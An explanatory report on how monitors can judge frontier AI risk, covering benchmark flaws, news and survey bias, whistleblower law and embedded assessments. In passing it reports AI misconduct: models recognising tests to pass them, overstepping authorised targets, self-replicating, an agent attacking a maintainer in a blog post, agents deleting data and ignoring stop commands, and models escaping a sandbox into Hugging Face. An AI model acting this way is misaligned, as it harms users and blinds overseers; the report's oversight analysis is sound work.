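Secrecy does harm even when the reasons for it are good. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the study of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for outsiders to simply audit companies' claims. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine its developers. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. An auditor in a mature field can check a company's figures against an accepted standard and keep the details private, but in this field researchers need to see the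 evidence and argue about it before there can be a standard.

Assessments don't have to involve as much secrecy as the November one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR noted in the text. This may be because the subject was less commercially sensitive than the causes of Anthropic's speed.

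When a company insists on redactions, the terms affect whether readers can tell what is missing. In the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, whereas an ordinary system card gives no sign of what the company left out.

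Evidence that is too sensitive to share with competitors may still be safe to share with legislators. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that legislators ask for the full version of METR's report. They could then check METR's judgement without the details being published, provided that they could keep the details secret and had staff who could understand them.

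## What do benchmarks miss?

Anyone can test a released model, so outsiders don't have to rely on its developer's claims about what it can do. They usually test it by running benchmarks. Both of the broad international reviews and the UK's AI Security Institute use benchmarks as a main source, so a weakness that most benchmarks share would affect several monitors at once.

### From a score to a risk

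Suppose a new model breaks into 60 of the 100 programs in a hacking benchmark. A monitoring body that concludes from this that cyberattacks will get worse assumes several things. The 60% has to reflect skill rather than leaked answers or faulty tests. The skill has to carry over to real networks, which have alarms and people who respond to them. Attackers also have to get access to the model and do better with it than with their existing tools.

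Inferring a low risk from a low score also requires assuming that the testers gave the model suitable tools and enough time, and that the model performed as well as it could.

Even a sound score can be hard to interpret. A rise from 60% to 70% might mean more routine break-ins or the first successes against well-built software. Scores usually rank models roughly correctly, but they don't show how much more dangerous one model is than another.

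### Ceilings

METR tried to give scores a clearer meaning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the model may finish much faster. To estimate the horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives models the same tasks and fits a curve to the results.

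In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In an invented example where h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time. If β is 0.5, its 80% horizon is only 45 minutes.

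The method needs enough tasks that the model usually fails, and METR had too few of them for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR had 19 software tasks it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

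On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was roughly on trend, partly because of a small amount of evidence that Anthropic had shared. When a benchmark lacks hard enough tasks, even an independent tester may have to rely on evidence from the company.

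METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reported that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

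Scores on ARC-AGI-3 reached the ceiling even faster. It consists of simple turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out. When the nonprofit ARC Prize launched it on 25 March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in early September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

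Much of that rise may come from how ARC Prize ran the test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with that setup and 99.9% with an adapted one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% only with the adapted setup, compared with 70.3% on the standard one.

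The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapted score is probably more relevant for judging danger, because someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to limit it to the standard setup. Neither score shows that the model can do everything a person can. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

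SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. Developers routinely reported their scores when they released new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting its scores.

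OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. A correct fix that used another name would have failed.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model with perfect skill and no inside knowledge might therefore score no higher than about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which someone could easily have mistaken for a slowdown in AI progress.

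The benchmark's scores can also be too high, because its problems and solutions are online and can end up in training data. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Since flawed tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, it is hard to tell whether a given score is too high or too low.

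OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the best model must have passed some of the broken tasks, partly because some tests accepted incomplete work.

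OpenAI has an interest here because both benchmarks rank its products against competitors' products. But it published examples that others can check, and Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Three experts reviewed every problem before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and still missed these faults. A monitoring body with a small staff is unlikely to do better on its own.

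### Two verdicts on self-replication

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested two open models in December 2024 and 32 AI systems in early 2025. They concluded that some could already copy themselves without human help. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was less alarmed. In a 2025 risk report, it put most of its own, partly newer selection of models in the green zone for self-replication, the lowest of three risk levels. It put some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in the yellow zone, the middle level.

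The choice of models may explain part of the difference, but such verdicts can also depend heavily on how the test is designed. To copy itself, a model has to find its own files, get access to a machine that can run them, move them there, start the copy and check that it works. A tester can make this easier by supplying tools, explaining where the files are or letting the model copy itself on the same machine. Testers can also disagree about whether a copy has to survive attempts to shut it down.

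Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing each of five independent steps. It will complete all five in about 33% of attempts. If the tester does three of the steps for it, the figure rises to 64%. If it has to do all five but gets ten attempts and needs only one success, the figure is 98%. Two laboratories could therefore report very different results for this model without either making a mistake.

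Published hacking tests measure success differently. The AI Security Institute reports average success per attempt, while OpenAI counts some of its simulated attacks as successful if the model manages them at least once in 16 attempts. Counting any success makes sense if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but it misleads if the first failure would set off an alarm. A monitoring body should therefore record the test conditions along with the result.

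### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues say in the International AI Safety Report 2026 that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement shows why good results can be hard to interpret. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Better training may well explain the improvement, but a model that stayed within its target because it recognised the test would also score zero.

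Suppose, using invented numbers, that a monitoring body thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would overstep its limits in real use, and that a safe model would always pass the test. If an unsafe model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 2%. If an unsafe model would usually recognise the test and so pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9%.

In tests of ability, a model's success is stronger evidence than its failure. If a model writes a working attack program, it is able to write one, whatever led it to try, unless the answer leaked. A model that fails may have the ability but not have tried.

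### Checking scores against other evidence

A model that does well on written biology tests may not help people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. A model can explain a procedure correctly to someone who still lacks the practical skill to carry it out.

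This trial provides much more direct evidence about novices than exam questions do, but it was small enough that it could have missed a modest benefit, and it provides little evidence about experts. It also used models from mid-2025, which were more than half a year old when the results appeared in February 2026. Newer models might help more.

Randomised trials can be quicker. METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. The pilot covered only one task, but it measured what people achieve with a model, which is closer to what a monitor wants to know.

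Hacking is harder to settle. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It used about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, to estimate that the model was seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months).

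Several of those scores came from system cards or other company announcements, so Epoch AI's index was not fully independent of the companies. Early comparisons with GPT-5.5 had also confused people, because some comparisons used a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview and others used benchmarks on which both models already scored near the top.

The best models already scored near the maximum on every benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI looked at the flaws organisations had disclosed. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four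 false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was than its predecessors.

The AI Security Institute ran its own tests and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, described the model as a step up when hacking abilities were already improving rapidly. But Tom Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Epoch AI had used a newer benchmark, ExploitBench, because models could still score higher on it. By September, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%.

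Benchmarks can also exaggerate how well models do ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard it expects of employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

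METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, so these gaps are mainly a problem for people who read its chart as a forecast of automated work. The gaps are less reassuring about hacking, because exploiting a known flaw is unusually similar to a benchmark task. An attack program either works or doesn't, and a computer can check it at once. Growing a virus in a laboratory is much less like a benchmark task.

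### Why monitors still need them

Despite these faults, benchmark trends have predicted much of AI's recent progress. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and in January METR (2026) found the same long-run rate after expanding its set of tasks. Extending that trend would have correctly predicted that models would move from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take hours.

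If anything, the trend line was too low. In January 2026, Cotra estimated that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, but guessed 24 hours because progress seemed to be speeding up. After seeing the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised this to over 100 hours. A forecast about models that answer without writing out their reasoning was also too low. Its median prediction was that their time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put GPT-6 Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026.

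Benchmarks are also quick and fairly cheap. ARC Prize's best runs of GPT-6 Astra cost $19,000 to $26,000, and a tester can repeat a run on the next model the day it comes out. A laboratory trial needs new volunteers and months of work each time. METR's much deeper assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks and depended on the company's cooperation.

Anyone can inspect a public benchmark. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because the problems, tests and original solutions were all public, but publishing them also let the answers get into training data. Keeping tasks private, as the AI Security Institute does with some of its questions, prevents most leaks but leaves outsiders unable to check the grading. One compromise would be to let a few independent reviewers audit the private tasks, and to publish each set once it has become too easy for current models.

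## How do news, online discussion and expert surveys skew the picture?

Unlike benchmarks, which measure only what someone has thought to test, news, online discussion and expert surveys can pick up almost anything. But what they show depends on which stories people repeat and which experts the surveyors ask.

A story about AI often starts with one document, such as a company announcement. Commentators repeat it, news sites write about it, and other sites rewrite those articles. Scanning software may then collect each version as a separate item. For example, the OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), which is a set of press articles about research that OpenAI itself did with the evaluator Apollo Research.

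### One study, twenty stories

On 27 March 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the study in which Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 scheming-related incidents in posts on X. The Guardian covered the study. Slashdot's *Number of AI Chatbots Ignoring Human Instructions Increasing, Study Says* quoted the Guardian, and TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026) also credited the Guardian.

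The OECD monitor's entry on the same story, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), gathers 15 articles from 27 and 28 March, eight in English and seven in Greek. The monitor classed 14 as reporting an AI incident and the other, about the same study, as reporting only a hazard, meaning that harm could follow but had not yet happened.

Some retellings introduced errors. Common Dreams (2026) wrote that AI systems were scheming "nearly five times as often" as in October, but the study had counted reports of scheming, which can increase even if scheming doesn't. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* gave the number of transcripts as over 18,000 instead of 183,420. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins credited the findings to both the think tank and the UK's AI Security Institute, which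 had only funded the work. Someone who saw two of these versions could easily mistake them for separate studies because the figures and credited authors differ.

These five retellings and the OECD's 15 articles make 20 items, but all of them rest on one study, so the fivefold rise effectively has one source. Bordoloi, a columnist for the website Sify, complained that just about everyone had picked up the report with very little thought about its method.

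### What users notice

The study did deserve attention. Users put AI systems into far more situations than testers can, and they sometimes notice failures that no test was designed to find. The highest-scoring incident was probably one of these. An AI agent proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and when the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice.

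Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found models that mistook a real user for a tester and changed their answers accordingly. A laboratory test cannot reveal this mistake, because there the model really is being tested.

The main difficulty is verification. The researchers collected only posts with an image or a link to a shared chat, and anyone can doctor a screenshot, though not a shared chat. In the Matplotlib case, Shambaugh published an account and the agent's owner released its instructions, which did not call for the agent's behaviour. Most cases have less evidence, and the researchers looked into the background of only some of them.

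They relied mostly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether a post was credible, though some of the posts were about Claude itself. On 52 sample posts, its scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two expert reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that the model judges posts much as an expert would, but experts can also believe a convincing fake.

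The total of 698 incidents includes many weak cases. About three quarters got the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only 30 scored 7 or more, and none got the top score of 9.

Counting incidents was also difficult. Of the 895 posts that passed the scoring stage, 112 were about one case in which an agent deleted a user's emails and ignored commands to stop. The software correctly merged those posts into one incident, but it also merged six unrelated cases of Claude deleting people's data, which the researchers then separated by hand.

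The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter increased only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't account for the whole rise. But companies released several new agents during those months, so people may have been using agents more, or getting better at documenting what went wrong. Nobody outside the companies knows the total number of conversations, so outsiders can't calculate the rate of incidents per conversation.

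Many of the incidents may also be the result of incompetence. When a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, it deleted the entire contents of a drive, including years of photographs. A misunderstood instruction is much weaker evidence that AI systems are starting to pursue their own goals than a deliberate deletion would be. The researchers found that the more severe harms were especially hard to attribute to scheming.

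X's users are disproportionately technology professionals, so the study probably over-represents coding agents and under-represents AI in hospitals and schools. Confidentiality rules also stop many professionals from posting what they see. The researchers compare their method to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Officials can't be sure that every report is right, but they can use clusters of similar reports to decide where to look.

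### What newspapers cover

Journalists are independent of AI companies and can uncover harms that the companies would rather not discuss. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined which AI risks journalists write about. They searched a global news database for 40 AI-related terms and found 921,057 links from outlets in six countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. Of these, 178,172 were from a list of established news sites. They could retrieve only 31,252 of those articles because the rest had disappeared or required payment or registration.

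OpenAI's GPT-4o then identified 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI and sorted the effects into the seven categories of the MIT Risk Repository. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned each of four of these categories. An article could mention more than one category.

| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
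|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

Some of this variation may reflect real differences in how AI affects each country. But a monitor that ranked global risks from South African news would put economic and social harm well ahead of malicious use, while one using British news would put malicious use slightly ahead.

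Journalists in all six countries wrote least about over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency, a category that appeared in 9.3% of articles. This may be because people tend to hand over decisions to AI gradually, without any single event to report.

Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets, a higher share than in any other group. Social, economic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7% of right-leaning outlets' articles, compared with 35% to 40% in the other groups.

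Outlets could also mean different things by the same risk. In the discrimination category, right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets reported that police had wrongly arrested a pregnant woman because of a facial recognition error. On safety failures, left-leaning outlets wrote about guardrails that were easy to break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about human extinction and loss of control. A monitoring body that only counted articles by category would miss these differences.

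The researchers advise using news to complement other evidence and allowing for each outlet's country and politics. Their own sample is also biased, because it includes only articles in English and few from behind paywalls. They took 31 of the 40 search terms from New York Times articles, so an American newspaper's vocabulary partly determined what counted as AI news in India. The study measures attention rather than accuracy, so it can't show which country's newspapers covered the risks most realistically.

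### What scanning software changes

In *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence tools*, Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe two free programs they built for scanning developments in health care. One of them, SCANAR, runs a list of searches on Google News and collects up to 100 results for each. It also records how many new articles each search added, so others can repeat the scan and see which searches mostly returned duplicates.

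SCANAR ranks articles first by how high Google placed them and then by how many of the searches found them. Its ranking therefore depends on Google's unpublished judgement of relevance and favours stories that match the scanners' keywords in several ways. SCANAR treats two results as duplicates only if both the headline and the web address match, so it would count the 15 articles in the OECD's entry as 15 separate items, even though two of the Greek ones had the same headline.

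The other program, AIDOC, helps people decide what to read. A person marks at least three relevant items, and the program moves the items that most resemble them to the top of the list. In tests, this could in theory have saved about 65% of the reading while finding 95% of the relevant items. But people can't normally tell when they have found 95%. When Schmidt and colleagues added a rule for when to stop reading, the saving fell to about 20%.

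Losing 5% of the relevant items would matter little in many projects, but it could matter more in horizon scanning, because a program that ranks items by their resemblance to earlier examples may put the most unfamiliar ones at the bottom. A report of a new kind of AI failure might look nothing like the three examples the scanners started with.

Chatbots can suggest new things to look for, but their suggestions may be conventional. In *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 what types of weak signal could warn of a disease outbreak. They then asked which signals might predict the disease's spread beyond the initial outbreak and got practically the same answer. Current models would probably do better. Miles and colleagues recommend asking the question in several ways and having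 experts check the answers.

Searching in more languages reduces language bias but doesn't always add evidence. In one case, the OECD's monitor found seven Greek articles in addition to English ones, but they all covered the same British study.

### Which experts?

The choice of respondents can skew a survey as much as keywords and viral stories can skew other sources. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of the American public. It found that 91% of the staff who responded, but only 39% of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

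*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean-language summary, reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees answered mostly the same questions in August. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but when the researchers put their answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median for American economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% for employees and 5.4% for the public. A government preparing for the economic effects of AI would make very different plans depending on which group it believed.

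The employees may know more, since some of them work with unreleased models. Many also presumably joined an AI company because they already expected a lot from AI, and many stand to gain if the company succeeds. The survey can't separate these explanations.

A panel of outside experts gave what looks like a much more cautious answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens,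 the median expert put the date at 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 2047.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's survey, because the questions are different. An AI system could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still be worse than a good lawyer at legal work, or too expensive to replace one. The same person could reasonably expect the discovery by 2030 and the panel's version of AGI in 2050.

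For the panel's question, panellists also have to predict what other panellists will agree on, which is not quite the same as predicting what will be true. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report in an earlier round after critics found an error involving a question of this kind.

Experts and the public answer the same questions about AI differently. The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Among experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. A monitoring body that consulted only experts would therefore get earlier forecasts and a more positive view of AI's effects than one that also consulted the public.

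Even among experts, the forecasts a survey collects depend on who takes part. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. The vast majority of the forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

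Outside forecasters have sometimes greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). In the spring 2026 survey, the median forecasts for METR's time horizon at 80% success were between 3 and 4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

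Two examples aren't enough to show that company employees forecast better, especially since their predictions for 2030 are still untested. The examples do make it harder to dismiss the employees' expectations as self-interest. But readers can't tell from the survey's percentages what the employees have seen inside the company, or whether it would convince anyone else.

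## What can insiders and embedded assessors add?

In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a supposedly civilian research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while on a business trip to France. He revealed that the institute was part of a secret programme to develop biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had renounced in a 1972 treaty. Western agencies had long suspected a violation, but by a widely repeated estimate, the programme was about ten times as large as they had thought. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but much of the equipment inside could make vaccines as well as weapons, so the agencies needed an insider to explain what the work was for.

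Britain and the United States later got evidence from sources other than Pasechnik. In January 1991 their inspectors visited four of the programme's sites and saw enough to doubt their hosts' denials. Ken Alibek, the programme's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed. Pasechnik had run only one of many institutes, so his report was a reason to investigate further, and other sources supplied much of the detail.

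### What only insiders know

An employee of an AI company may know what an unreleased model can do, which tests the company skipped, who objected to a launch and was overruled, and whether staff follow the written safety policy. A company can leave all of this out of a system card without saying anything false.

Some evidence disappears before outsiders can look for it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, cites a study of one stage in the training of OpenAI's o3. During that stage, the rate at which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may later stop writing such thoughts down, so someone who tests only the finished version could miss a change that was visible during training.

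In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing final versions could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluation services, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting it, because testing a finished model can't prevent an accident that happened during development.

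### Legal channels

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI risks. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

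Lawmakers have since partly addressed that complaint. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Office channel | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
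| Who is protected | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including former staff and contractors | Employees and contractors, including former ones |
| For reporting what | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security flaws, or failures to deal with serious dangers |
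| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | The AI Office, anonymously if they wish | Federal authorities, Congress or the employer |
| Known use | The attorney general's first anonymised summary is due from January 2027 | Little public information | None |

SB 53 covers some dangers that break no law, but only if they pose a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It would probably not protect an engineer outside the safety teams who happened to see an alarming log, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person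 who made the report, and brief their directors every quarter.

The EU's protections are broader, but they have applied to the AI Act only since August 2026. They may also be of little help to an engineer in San Francisco in a dispute with an American employer. The federal bill would fill some of these gaps, but if Congress does not pass it before new members take their seats in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

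SB 53's whistleblower provisions don't protect people who go straight to the public, and EU rules do so only in limited circumstances, such as imminent danger. Yet one of the best-known insider warnings was made this way. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching the early stages of model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted a letter on X. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with very different views on AI to back the same bill. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the speaker of New York's city council then invited Coxon to a hearing and urged other AI whistleblowers to testify.

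Coxon warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. A monitoring body should want to know that someone with this experience believes this, even though it can't check the forecast.

### Why insiders may say too little or too much

Employees who own shares in their company could lose money if they expose a serious problem. They may also be loyal to colleagues, believe that the company is safer than its rivals, or fear for their jobs. All of this tends to discourage them from disclosing bad news, while a grievance tends to encourage it. People who resign in protest are also unlikely to be typical of those who stay.

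Even an honest employee with no stake in the outcome may see only part of what is happening. An engineer might notice that someone switched off a monitor but not know that another team replaced it with a better one. The head of safety might describe a policy without knowing that engineers routinely ignore it.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard motives are to judge from outside. In October 2026, three dismissed safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, alleged that the company had punished them on pretexts for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said the three had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) says they had been involved in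 investigating the Hugging Face attack.

The researchers have lost their jobs and OpenAI has a reputation to protect, so neither side is neutral. The researchers also said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI responded to this claim. Staff could be afraid even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because they may not know exactly what the company considers a breach of trust.

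Fear also makes silence less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitoring body sees a 30% chance that a company skipped a required test. If it did, 20 engineers know, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. Hearing nothing should lower the body's estimate to about 13%. If a colleague's dismissal has cut each engineer's chance of reporting to 1%, hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 26%.

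### Checking an insider's report

Suppose an engineer tells a monitoring body that a company released a model before finishing a biology test that its own policy requires. The body should first ask how the engineer knows, because someone who ran the test is a much better witness than someone who heard about it secondhand.

The next step is to work out what records would exist if the claim were true and if it were false. A finished test should have left dated results, a record of the computing time it used and probably a mention in the document that approved the release. If the body had given the claim a 40% probability, and these records would be missing 90% of the time if the claim were true but 15% of the time if it were false, finding them missing would raise the probability to 80%.

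Other witnesses help if they did not all learn of the skipped test from the same message. The body should question them separately and include someone who had no reason to object to the release. It should also hear the company's explanation once the source is safe, since another team may have run the test on a nearly identical version.

The company holds most of these records. An outside body can judge whether a story is consistent and whether the source was in a position to know, but it often can't check much more without legal powers or the company's permission.

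### GovAI's proposal for embedded assessments

Embedded assessments are meant to provide that access in advance, so that outsiders don't have to wait for an employee to take a risk. In GovAI's proposal, independent evaluators get much the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually while working in its offices. American regulators already station at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and bank supervisors keep a continuous presence at the largest banks.

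Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a company and its evaluators have to settle.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents, restrictions on those agents, model alignment | At least these three |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
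| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
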